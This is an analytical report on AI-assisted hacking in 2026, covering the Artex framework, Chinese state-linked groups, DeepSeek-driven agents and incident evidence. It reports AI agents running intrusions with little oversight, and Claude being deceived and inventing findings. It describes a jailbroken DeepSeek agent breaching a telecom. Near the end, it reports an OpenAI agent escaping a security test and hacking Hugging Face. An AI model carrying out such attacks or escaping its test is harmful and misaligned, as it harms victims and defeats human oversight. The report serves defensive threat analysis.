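Japan has the steepest official increase. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven.

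This is better evidence of real harm than a count of attempts, because each report concerns a breach. It also doesn't depend on how many customers a security firm has. But the regulator counts breaches whether or not the hackers used AI, which is the suspected cause of many but not all of them. A single break-in can also produce many reports if the victim holds data for other companies. And the figure doesn't separate Chinese state-linked groups from anyone else, so Japan's eightfold rise isn't directly comparable to TeamT5's doubling.

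On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The phrase doesn't indicate the scale of the rise. The centre said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open-weight models or with illicitly resold access to other models. DeepSeek's models are cheap and open-weight, as are those of several other developers. The centre also said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. TeamT5's examples of address collecting and domain mapping were similarly ordinary.

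The FBI followed on December 5 with a public warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the term an executive order tells American agencies to use for AI.) Drawing partly on its own investigations and on reports from victims, the FBI said that hackers using AI had targeted organisations around the world since at least October, including governments and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI didn't say which agencies the hackers had targeted or who was responsible. The warning's technical description doesn't name a model either. CISA, the American civilian cyber agency, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

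These agencies have different sources and agree on the timing, so a general rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 is very likely. But a rise that began in September can't confirm the doubling TeamT5 had already reported in August. The hackers had also gained a new tool in the meantime.

### Artex

The tool is Artex, an agent framework for penetration testing, which means breaking into an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub on July 26, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). The Wall Street Journal has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese engineer. The FBI says Artex was first used maliciously no later than August.

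Artex had been public for only about four weeks when Bloomberg published TeamT5's claim, so it can explain very little of the doubling. It probably explains much of what happened afterwards.

The developer withdrew the code on October 8, saying that Artex was for learning and authorised tests and that its author had nothing to do with the attacks. By then other people had copies. Some altered and renamed the program, and someone began selling a version of it.

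Researchers have tried to measure the spread of Artex by scanning the internet for consoles, the control pages people use to operate it. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026) reported that the scanning company Censys found 1,465 computers with exposed consoles in early November. A month later, The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gave a total of 8,427, of which 7,596 had first appeared after the developer withdrew the code.

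Some of that growth is probably real, but the larger figure counts IP addresses, so a console that moves to a new address may be counted twice. Researchers also had little reason to look for Artex before it became notorious in October, so some old consoles would look new. Security staff and curious programmers install the tool too, so a console isn't necessarily a sign of an attack. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that looks for insecure systems, may provide more consistent data. Its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) announced daily scans for 15 tools of this kind.

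### Microsoft's Chinese group

The most detailed account of a Chinese state-linked group using Artex is Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on October 21. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0940 and has traced its activity to 2021. From September the group used Artex against hundreds of organisations around the world, including governments, defence companies, chipmakers and think tanks.

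Most of these attempts failed. In some that succeeded, the group went from choosing a target to controlling privileged accounts in under three hours, according to Greig (2026) in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*. Microsoft said the group had gained lasting access at "many organizations" but gave no number.

Over four days in October, Storm-0940 tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed sign-ins and that the hackers did not get in. A firm that counted sign-in attempts would have recorded an enormous surge, but nearly 98% of the activity came from agents trying accounts that had already locked.

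The group then turned to ConnectWise, an American company whose backup service has access to its customers' Microsoft 365 systems. The hackers used credentials stolen from that service to try to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated November 13, says the break-in had "enabled access" to those customers. The copy of the alert in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), from November 19, says "attempted sign-ins" instead. The weaker wording fits Microsoft's account better, because Microsoft didn't say how many customers the hackers had compromised and warned that a successful sign-in doesn't prove theft.

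Microsoft connected the ConnectWise break-in to Storm-0940 by matching IP addresses that ConnectWise had published with ones from its own investigations. The match is decent evidence that the same hackers carried out both sets of attacks. It doesn't show who employs them, so the link to the Chinese state depends on what Microsoft already knew about the group. ConnectWise's chief executive, Manny Rivelo, also said that the attackers appeared to be linked to the Chinese government, according to Lianhe Zaobao. His statement isn't fully independent confirmation, because he relied partly on Microsoft's analysis.

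The case supports TeamT5's overall account, since a state-linked group used AI to attack far more organisations than its staff could easily have handled by hand. But Microsoft published no earlier count for Storm-0940, so nobody outside the company can tell whether or by how much the group's attacks increased, or if they only became faster.

The rest of the autumn rise can't be attributed to Chinese state-linked groups either. Microsoft said hackers from various regions were using Artex. The best-known attacks with the tool hit South Korean banks in late September and early October. They came from an unidentified hacker whom CrowdStrike believes to be a Chinese speaker, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The FBI treats the attacks as financially motivated. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson,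 denied any knowledge of them.

### The breaches at American agencies

On December 4, The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China had most likely used Artex to break into several American government networks (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). Officials were most confident about the breach of a system that the CIA and other spy agencies use. Some officials and experts also thought that China-linked hackers had probably reached the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database for police forces across the country.

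The Times said it wasn't clear how significant the breaches were. The system that the CIA used was unclassified and held analysis of publicly available information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). But Lianhe Zaobao called the CIA and FBI networks "classified", whereas AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) called them only "sensitive".

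Reuters said it could not independently verify the Times report. The White House, the FBI and the Chinese embassy did not respond to its questions. The FBI's public warning a day later fits the story because it lists government and law enforcement among the targets, but the FBI did not blame China in it. For now the attribution depends on what officials and experts told one newspaper, and on research shared with it by the Texas security firm SpyCloud, which had studied a server that the hackers appeared to have rented.

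Officials told the Times that AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. If so, AI raised the number of attacks in this case, the effect TeamT5 described. But Joe Lin, who runs the American hacking company Twenty, said that attackers who use such tools give up stealth for speed, and the FBI likewise described Artex's traffic as noisy. Part of the autumn rise may therefore come from defenders noticing a larger share of attacks.

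### Which model does Artex run on?

Artex has no model of its own, so whoever installs it connects it to one. The FBI's list of possible models includes Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. The use of Artex in an attack is therefore not evidence that the attackers used DeepSeek. Constantin's summary of the Times story doesn't identify the model used in the breaches at American agencies, and neither Kapko nor Greig reports which one Storm-0940 used.

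In other cases investigators have been able to tell which models attackers used. The FBI wrote in its November alert that Chinese models were the most common on copies of Artex under attackers' control, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. It cited their price, abilities and lack of visible safeguards. Charles Li had told Bloomberg much the same in August.

The FBI's finding is probably the best support so far for TeamT5's claim about DeepSeek, but it is weaker than it might sound. The FBI did not publish the number of copies or DeepSeek's share of them. It also relied on outside research for this point, and it cites one of its two sources for the attacks on the South Korean banks as well. So the FBI may partly be repeating what security companies had learned from a handful of unsecured servers.

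CrowdStrike found one such server. The company's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traced the bank attacks to computers where the hacker had left files in open folders. Those files showed that Artex ran mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, according to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). The hacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, and probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. This is strong evidence of which model the hacker mainly used, but the hacker has no known tie to the state.

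CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a later case, in which a group used Artex with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets. "Panda" is CrowdStrike's label for groups it links to China. VAPOR PANDA may be the group Microsoft calls Storm-0940.

The table sets these findings beside TeamT5's claim.

| Who reported it | What they counted or described | Period | Attackers and model |
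|---|---|---|---|
| TeamT5 | Attacks by Chinese state-linked groups, which more than doubled | Not stated; before late August 2026 | Chinese state-linked groups; DeepSeek preferred |
| Taiwan's National Security Bureau | 2.63 million attacks a day on critical infrastructure, up 6% | 2025 | China; no model |
| Taiwan's digital ministry | AI-assisted attacks on government bodies | July 2026 | Attackers abroad; Open Claw, model unknown |
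| Japan's privacy regulator | 830 breach reports, against fewer than 200 a month in spring | October 1–16, 2026 | All attackers, with or without AI |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | "A marked rise" in attacks using AI agents | Since September 2026 | Attackers using cheap open-weight models or resold access |
| Microsoft | Hundreds of organisations targeted by one group | Since September 2026 | Storm-0940, tied to China; model not reported |
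| CrowdStrike | One espionage campaign | Reported October 2026 | VAPOR PANDA; DeepSeek and another model |
| FBI, November | Misuse of Artex | Since August 2026 | Various attackers; mostly DeepSeek Flash models |
| New York Times | Breaches at several American agencies | Reported November and December 2026 | Probably China-linked; model unknown |
| FBI, December | AI-enabled campaigns, without a total | Since October 2026 or earlier | Neither named |

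Apart from TeamT5, only Taiwan's security bureau compares Chinese attacks in two periods, and its figures stop at the end of 2025. The later evidence therefore gives more support to TeamT5's claim that Chinese hackers favour DeepSeek than to its claim that their attacks doubled.

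## Which parts of an attack do the hackers give to AI?

Chinese state-linked groups have used AI models at nearly every stage of an intrusion, from studying targets to moving through a victim's network. Most known cases involve preparation, especially writing code. No investigator has published how many hours a group saved by using AI, so any estimate must start from what the model did and how people would otherwise have done it.

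### Four sources of evidence

Google can see what hackers ask its Gemini models. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series of reports from February, May, September and November, draws on those requests and on break-ins that the company's Mandiant division investigated. A request shows what a hacker wanted, but Google often can't tell what the hacker did with the answer.

TrendAI reviewed the activity of state-aligned groups from January to June 2026. It describes cases rather than counting them. Some of its best evidence comes from files on the hackers' servers. AI appears in three of its nine descriptions of Chinese activity.

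Bitdefender, a Romanian security company, studied one espionage operation in depth. Zugec (2026) summarised the work in *SilkParasite*, titled after Bitdefender's name for the hackers. The investigation began with a single suspicious infection at a Central Asian government body in about October 2025. Over the following months, the researchers found seven families of remote-access malware, which lets hackers control someone else's computer, and five of them were new. The researchers did not have the hackers' prompts, so they inferred the use of AI mainly from the finished code, with only medium confidence.

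Cisco Talos studied prompt logs, the records of a user's requests that AI coding tools leave on a computer. These logs give the clearest view of how hackers and models divided the work. But most of the people in the study are criminals or people who search for software flaws, and they were careless enough to leave their logs where researchers could get them. The study is therefore better evidence about how hackers in general work with AI than about how Chinese state-linked groups do.

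### Studying and deceiving targets

Temp.HEX, a group based in China, used Gemini and other AI tools to gather detailed information on specific people, including some in Pakistan, and on separatist organisations in several countries. Google saw no attacks that resulted directly from this research, but Temp.HEX soon added similar Pakistani targets to its campaign. Basin Castle, another Chinese group, used models to profile important targets and to write and translate deceptive messages in local languages, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026).

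Some of SilkParasite's phishing documents impersonated ministries in Central Asia. Two others, a page for an invented energy-cooperation platform and an advertisement for cloud computing, were clearly AI-generated and looked poorly made. Zugec suspects that the hackers wanted them to blend in with the poor AI-made material that officials receive every day, but says the hackers may just have been saving effort.

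There is good evidence that the hackers use AI at this stage, because Google saw their requests. The evidence about results is weaker, since nobody has shown that AI-written messages deceived more people than messages the hackers wrote themselves.

### Writing exploits

Earth Krahang, which attacks governments and defence organisations, started with someone else's published demonstration code for a flaw in a WordPress add-on. The group used AI to extend the code to search automatically for vulnerable websites on a large scale. The hackers had also installed Trae, an AI coding tool from the Chinese company ByteDance, on the server they used to control their attacks. TrendAI does not report which model they used.

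This case is probably typical in that the group neither discovered the flaw nor wrote the first exploit. TeamT5's account of Grimfengxi's exploit code has too little detail to compare the two cases.

Some groups have also asked models to look for flaws nobody knows about. Google reported in May that a group it calls UNC2814 used Gemini to examine the software inside routers and other devices. Other hackers gave a model a collection of more than 85,000 old flaws from a Chinese reporting platform, hoping it would review code more like an expert. Google did not report that either effort found anything.

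Google's strongest example of AI saving labour at this stage is the North Korean group APT45, which sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google judged that managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI.

### Building malware and hiding the traffic

Earth Naga wrote a malicious script by "vibe coding", which means telling a model what you want and asking for changes until the program works. TrendAI found several versions of the script on one of the group's servers, with the model's replies still in the code as comments. This is much firmer evidence of AI use than Bitdefender had for SilkParasite.

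Other groups used models more for advice and help. UNC795, also based in China, used Gemini several days a week to fix its code and do research, though Google said the model refused to build things that broke its rules. Hackers probably from APT41 asked Gemini to explain publicly available tools, translate code and solve problems as they came up.

APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on an application for managing a fleet of devices, including routers. Google thinks the group meant to pass its traffic through these devices to hide where its attacks came from. An application like this doesn't break into anything, so a victim would probably never find evidence that AI helped write it.

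### Working inside the network

The attack on an organisation in Thailand, possibly by Earth Lamia, is TrendAI's only Chinese case in which a model worked inside a victim's network. Claude Code scanned the network, collected passwords and tried to break into other machines. The named software flaws it tried to exploit had all been public since 2021 or earlier. TrendAI does not report whether the attempts succeeded.

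Basin Castle's hackers used AI models in a smaller role, asking for help when commands failed on computers they had already entered. SecurityWeek reported that APT24 used Gemini at the end of an operation to research how to anonymize leaked data before passing it to journalists and influencers.

Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* that some China-linked hackers have run AI inside cloud accounts they had broken into. The victim then pays for the computing power, and outsiders have less chance to monitor how the hackers use the AI, so this saves the hackers money and reduces their exposure more than it saves them labour.

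### How much work does AI save?

Using a model to write code can create work as well as save it. Cisco Talos followed one person who ran a bulk-email operation and often gave the AI instructions as short as "u do it". The AI built most of the system, but it spent a substantial share of the recorded sessions fixing problems its own earlier changes had caused. One fault, which made Gmail restrict the messages, persisted throughout those sessions.

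Talos also found that skilled hackers got far more out of the models than novices did. This suggests that experienced Chinese groups benefit a lot, since they can spot bad code and know what to ask for. The table gives rough judgements based on the cases above, because nobody has measured the savings.

| Work | Likely saving per target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling people and writing messages | Large | It consists mostly of reading, summarising and translating |
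| Collecting internet addresses, as Teleboyi did | Small | Ordinary tools had already automated it |
| Adapting a public exploit | Fairly large | The model writes most of the code, but someone has to check that it works |
| Finding unknown flaws | Unclear | Google described Chinese attempts without reporting a success |
| Writing malware | Large for a first version, smaller for a reliable one | Testing and concealment still take skill |
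| Moving through a network | Unclear | The result of the Thai case is unknown |

AI can save hackers a lot of work on each target without producing an equal rise in successful attacks. One French-speaking hacker in the Talos study used AI to turn published research into a system for stealing passwords and other secrets. The hacker listed 9,180 computers, and the files that Talos recovered held data from 54 targets, or about 0.6%.

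### Does cheap malware hide the hackers?

A good remote-access program used to take skilled people a long time to write, so groups often kept theirs for years, which helped analysts link their attacks. Uren argues that AI weakens this clue, because a disciplined group can now maintain several families of malware and switch between them. Publishing details of the group's tools also harms it less, since it can replace them fairly quickly.

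Suppose a group breaks into 12 organisations with one program. An analyst who examines any two victims can connect them. If the group instead uses four programs, each on three victims, then each victim shares its program with only two of the other 11, and the chance that two randomly chosen victims match falls from 100% to 18%.

Bitdefender connected all seven of SilkParasite's malware families, although the hackers had written them in four different programming languages. The hackers had used one family, DriveSilkRAT, to install the other six over time. They also started most of the families the same way, by hiding them behind legitimate programs. To prevent Bitdefender from linking the families, the hackers would have needed separate victims, servers and delivery methods as well as separate code. A model can help with some of that, but keeping all of those separate is harder than writing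 another program.

SilkParasite is also weaker evidence for Uren's argument than it first appears. Uren attributes all seven malware families to one group, but two of them were already known. Researchers had linked SpiceRAT to a China-based group called SneakyChef, and BloodAlchemy comes from a line of malware that circulates among Chinese groups. Zugec describes signs of AI in the code, such as leftover test functions and placeholder encryption keys, for only three of the seven. Another of these signs is that two families in different programming languages have much the same design, as if a model had written both from one plan, but human programmers could have done that too.

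Bitdefender declined to name the group behind SilkParasite, and Malpedia, a reference catalogue of malware, lists it as a cluster of activity rather than an established group. Bitdefender's reasons were unrelated to AI. It pointed out that Chinese groups share tools and that IP addresses are only circumstantial evidence, both of which were true before language models. Its case for a link to China, again with medium confidence, rested partly on the choice of victims and on addresses belonging to the state telecoms company China Unicom, and writing new code doesn't remove either clue.

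AI can also leave its own clues, like the comments in Earth Naga's script. But hackers can easily delete them, and they may become less useful as more groups rely on the same few models and the groups' code starts to look alike.

Uren is probably right that matching code will become a less reliable way to attribute attacks, but analysts can still compare servers, targets and working habits. The public hears mainly about the connections analysts managed to make, so it is difficult to judge how much harder attribution has already become.

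### Faster work or new abilities?

In February, Google wrote that it had not yet seen state groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape", a finding that covered the last quarter of 2025. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published three months before that statement, had described a shift from productivity gains to malware that uses AI while it runs. Both can be true, since a new kind of malware can appear without making much difference.

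Google's later reports are harder to reconcile with the February finding. In May, Google described the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that it believed hackers had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second step of a two-step login, though the attacker still needed a valid password. In September, Google reported a campaign in which an AI coding tool planned and carried out a mass theft of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours. By October 30, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was describing "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions", and Google subtitled its November report "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

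Google clearly changed its view during the year, but the most novel of these cases came from hackers outside the Chinese state-linked groups. Criminals developed the zero-day exploit and ran the six-hour campaign. Russian-speaking hackers carried out what Google called the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The Chinese groups in the September report were at an earlier stage. One wanted Gemini's help to design an automated system for testing networks, and another was experimenting with a system to break in and continue the attack afterwards (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). Storm-0940's use of Artex that autumn went well beyond these efforts.

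Google never defined "breakthrough", so there is no fixed standard for deciding when hackers reached one. Google also sells protection against the attacks it describes. On the day of its November report, it promoted its defences in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026). The individual cases therefore deserve more weight than the headlines.

In the months before TeamT5 went public, hackers seem to have used AI mainly to speed up routine work. Recorded Future (2026), an American threat-intelligence firm, concluded that AI-enabled attacks in the first half of 2026 "remained mostly additive to established intrusion tradecraft". The Chinese cases that TrendAI described fit that conclusion. TrendAI reported no use of AI in some of the most inventive techniques, such as controlling malware through unsent email drafts.

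AI can give some hackers abilities that others already have. Cisco Talos found a person who understood little about programming but used AI to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Large Chinese espionage groups already have people who can write malware, so AI mostly makes them faster. A small contractor may not have such people, and AI could let it take on jobs it would otherwise turn down.

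## How far can DeepSeek carry out an attack by itself?

A DeepSeek model can run long stretches of an attack without new instructions. In November 2026, researchers described one that had broken into a European telecoms company with very little direction. But in the May 2026 case, which has the fullest public record, the model didn't break into anything, and its operator got better results by hand.

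### The operator in Zhuhai

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, published its investigation of the May case on July 30. Infobae later combined it with TeamT5's findings. The operator, knaithe, is based in the southern city of Zhuhai, looks for software flaws and runs an automated news feed about new ones. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Unit 42's researchers believed the operator was independent of any state-supported organisation. The case is therefore evidence of what a DeepSeek model can do, but not of how Chinese state-linked groups use one.

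The operator connected DeepSeek's hosted service to Hermes, a free agent framework, and sent it tasks through the messaging app Telegram. Unit 42 did not say which DeepSeek model the operator used. The V4 preview had come out a few weeks earlier.

Unit 42 reconstructed one session, on May 7, from the agent's logs. The researchers recovered the operator's first task but no later instructions. The model probably made the later decisions on its own, although the operator could have sent messages that the researchers didn't find.

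### What the model did on May 7

The model started with Langflow, a program for building AI applications, which had a serious, publicly known flaw. It downloaded someone else's exploit and used FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected systems, to find 84 systems running Langflow. A scan found that one of them ran a vulnerable version, but the exploit failed there because it also depended on how the owner had set up Langflow. The model wrote that the number of exploitable systems was "probably 0" and stopped trying to exploit Langflow, which was sensible with so few targets.

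The model then looked for a flaw with more potential victims. It compared how many systems ran each of ten types of product, and it ranked recent exploits on GitHub by how many users had starred, or bookmarked, them. An exploit with 258 stars targeted n8n, a program for automating routine office work, and one of the flaws it used had the highest possible severity score. The model treated the stars as a sign that hackers were already using the exploit widely. This reasoning was weak because people also star exploits out of curiosity or to defend against them. But n8n did offer far more targets. FOFA listed 647,017 systems worldwide, including 25,209 in China.

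The model sampled about 100 of the Chinese systems and probed about 40 to see which version they ran. Most didn't respond. Three had vulnerable versions, and one of those had the kind of web forms the exploit needed, but they required a login. The model then reread the exploit code and found that it worked only on forms open to anyone. It scanned more than 50 other systems without finding an open form, and the recovered log ends there.

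The model made much the same mistake twice. Each time, it picked a flaw because it looked severe or popular, then tried the exploit on real systems before properly considering its requirements. An experienced hacker would probably have read the requirements first. Still, after its first failure the model found a new line of attack without help, which ordinary scanning software can't do because it only runs the checks it has been given.

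Unit 42 thought the model had probably kept the sample small to save computing power. The operator may have missed a chance to break in as a result. Although none of the roughly 100 systems checked was exploitable, up to about 3% of all the systems could still have been, or roughly 750 of the 25,209, if the sample was typical. A simple script could have checked the rest using little computing power.

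Unit 42 also wrote that the system had done "hundreds of hours" of manual targeting work in minutes. That estimate seems too high. Even at ten minutes each, a person could check 100 systems in about 17 hours, and few hackers would do that job by hand.

### What the operator achieved by hand

All the confirmed results came from the operator's manual attacks, which used conventional scripts and different software flaws. The operator took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems that used Marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code. These 14 successes are about 3% of the more than 460 targets that the operator and the agent tried to attack between them. The real number may be higher because the operator deleted a list of targets from another batch of attacks before Unit 42 found the files.

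The operator's manual work was also more focused than the model's. The operator attacked a government body in Malaysia repeatedly over several days and tried to hide where the later attempts came from. The model's targets were all in China, and Unit 42 thought the model had chosen them indiscriminately.

This isn't a clean contest between a person and a model. They worked on different flaws, and a human hacker using the same n8n exploit would also have failed on systems without an open form. The manual attacks may have involved AI too. The operator had given Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, access to the folders where the exploits were developed, and Unit 42 noticed that these folders matched the successful campaigns. It could not confirm that Codex had helped, because the operator had limited the storage of its responses. (OpenAI said its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules.)

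Unit 42 argued that the agent had narrowly failed, since systems with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. That is true, but one could say the same of most failed attacks. Unit 42 also argued that the direction of progress mattered more than the result of any one campaign, and later cases have supported this.

IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* quotes Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, on the operator's results: "Overall, they weren't very successful." He said the same was true of most AI attacks his team was seeing. Unit 42's written conclusion had said that AI let the operator "dramatically increase the speed and scale" of the campaigns. Both statements can be true, but Piazza's gives a better idea of the damage.

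### How the agent exposed its operator

Unit 42 learned all this because the agent made a mistake. In response to a Telegram command, it started a file server in the operator's home folder instead of a separate one. Anyone on the internet could then download the exploit scripts, target lists, keys to the operator's AI accounts and the agent's own logs.

The operator had been fairly careful until then, emptying exploit folders after use. A person setting up the same server would probably have remembered what else was in the home folder. Agents therefore create a new risk for the hackers who use them, especially when nobody checks each step.

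The mistake also affects how much we can learn about other agents from this case. A well-run agent could break into more systems and leave much less to study.

### Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign

Another group had got further with Claude Code eight months before the Zhuhai session. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

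The hackers had built an agent framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. They also misled Claude about the purpose of the work. People chose the targets. They also had to approve moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, using stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take.

In one example Anthropic gave, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude searched a victim's database for two to six hours, and the human review took five to twenty minutes.

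Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the "tactical" work. It based this on the pace, number and pattern of requests but didn't define a unit of work. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. If each request counts as one unit, a fast machine will account for most of the work even when people make the difficult decisions.

Claude also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check its findings. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The notes that Unit 42 published show a different weakness in the DeepSeek model in Zhuhai, which reported that it was stuck but had chosen its exploits badly.

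### The dispute over Anthropic's account

Some security researchers thought Anthropic had claimed too much. CyberScoop collected several of their objections in *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* and questioned Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no technical traces that defenders could search for, and that it described familiar techniques that existing tools could detect. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the traces privately with companies and research labs. Everyone else has to trust Anthropic's account, much as they have to trust TeamT5's. Beaumont is right about the techniques, and Anthropic itself said the hackers relied mostly on open-source tools. But this does little to weaken the claim about automation, because a model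 that runs ordinary tools for hours still saves people's time.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cyber agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated, which ones standard tools could have done just as well, or how often people had to step in. Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, but Anthropic published no comparison to support this.

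Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when they could run a private one that nobody else could monitor. Saade suggested they wanted to be noticed, as a message to Washington. They may simply have thought Claude was better at the job. Charles Li of TeamT5 said Chinese hackers want Western models despite the extra effort. Klein based the link to China on evidence that included overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and targets that suited the Ministry of State Security. The hackers also kept office hours and took weekends off.

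Klein and the critics disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Klein said that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and that people had done it. Claude also had to wait for human review before moving from finding a target's systems to testing them. "That's why we said it's not fully automatic or fully agentic," Klein told CyberScoop. Some coverage exaggerated the results. CyberScoop began its article by saying that the hackers used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic said they had targeted about 30 and breached a few.

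Claude may have been better at hacking in 2025 than DeepSeek's model was in 2026, but these two cases can't establish that, because the operators used them differently. The people using Claude had a framework designed for their operation, chose their targets and reviewed the results at each stage. The Zhuhai operator gave a general-purpose framework one task and apparently left it to run on its own.

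### The agent in Thailand's finance ministry

The Hermes framework turned up again in July 2026, this time in an espionage operation. Hunt.io and Diachenko (2026), in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, described three open folders that they had found on a server in Hong Kong. The folders held 585 files, including malware, stolen passwords, scripts written specifically for the ministry's systems and some of the agent's logs. (Hunt.io is a threat-intelligence firm, and Bob Diachenko is a security researcher and journalist.)

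The operator had set the agent to run commands without asking for approval. According to its logs, it explored computers in the ministry's network, looked for ways to gain more control over them, and searched a folder that contained personnel records going back to 2012. The hackers had compromised several of the ministry's systems, but Hunt.io found no evidence that they had taken the documents.

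Hunt.io said that the agent had "largely driven" the attack, but the evidence it published for this is fairly thin. It consists mainly of five log files, and much of their content came from a standard free program that checks a computer for weaknesses. The logs also indicate that the operator told the agent to search at least one folder, so the agent had some direction even though it was working without approval. Hunt.io couldn't determine how the hackers first got in, so a person may have broken into the ministry and then set the agent to work inside it.

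Hunt.io did not name the model behind the AI agent, so the case doesn't show whether DeepSeek can carry out an attack by itself. The firm had low-to-medium confidence that the hackers spoke Chinese, and it didn't link them to a known group. Thailand's finance ministry has not publicly acknowledged the intrusion, according to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*.

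The Thai case is most useful as evidence about the later stages of an attack, which the agent in Zhuhai never reached because it didn't get into a system. The Thai logs show that an agent can do at least the routine exploration of a network without anyone approving each command.

### Later agents that got in

By the autumn, a DeepSeek agent had succeeded where the one in Zhuhai had failed. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Malbear Labs found more than 70 transcripts of an agent's sessions in another open folder. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek Flash, spent over two weeks attacking a European telecoms provider and 13 organisations that used the provider's data centre and cloud services.

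It entered the provider's network through a flaw that Cisco had fixed in its software in August. It then used two much older flaws to get into other machines. When security software blocked one of its attempts, it tried another approach without being told to, and when a tool for moving traffic through the network stopped working, it wrote a replacement.

The operator gave the agent very little help. The operator's messages, translated from Chinese, included "Go on" and "Stop". The operator also chose a part of the network to attack, ruled out three machines and asked about flaws the agent had listed. Malbear concluded that the operator had delegated the intrusion and checked in occasionally.

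Some of the results are uncertain. According to Malbear, the transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of login details. But the claim that it reached millions of patient records comes from the agent's own reports, which call for caution because Claude made things up in 2025. Malbear did not say whether it had checked the claims with the victims, or whether all 13 organisations had been breached. It did not link the operator to a state.

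The kind of task may explain part of the difference from Zhuhai. The Zhuhai agent tried one exploit at a time on many unrelated systems, and one missing condition was enough to rule out each system. The telecoms agent had two weeks to find any way through one large network, so a failed attempt mattered much less. The telecoms agent may also have had a better model, since DeepSeek released a new version of Flash in September, but Mascellino's article doesn't specify which version it used.

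Stronger models had already gone further. In July, an agent running on some of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped from a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026). The Record reported that the agent had exploited two previously unknown flaws and used stolen credentials. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials, according to *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026). No hacker had sent the agent there, so the incident is strong evidence that a model can complete a break-in by itself, though it doesn't show that DeepSeek's models could have done the same.

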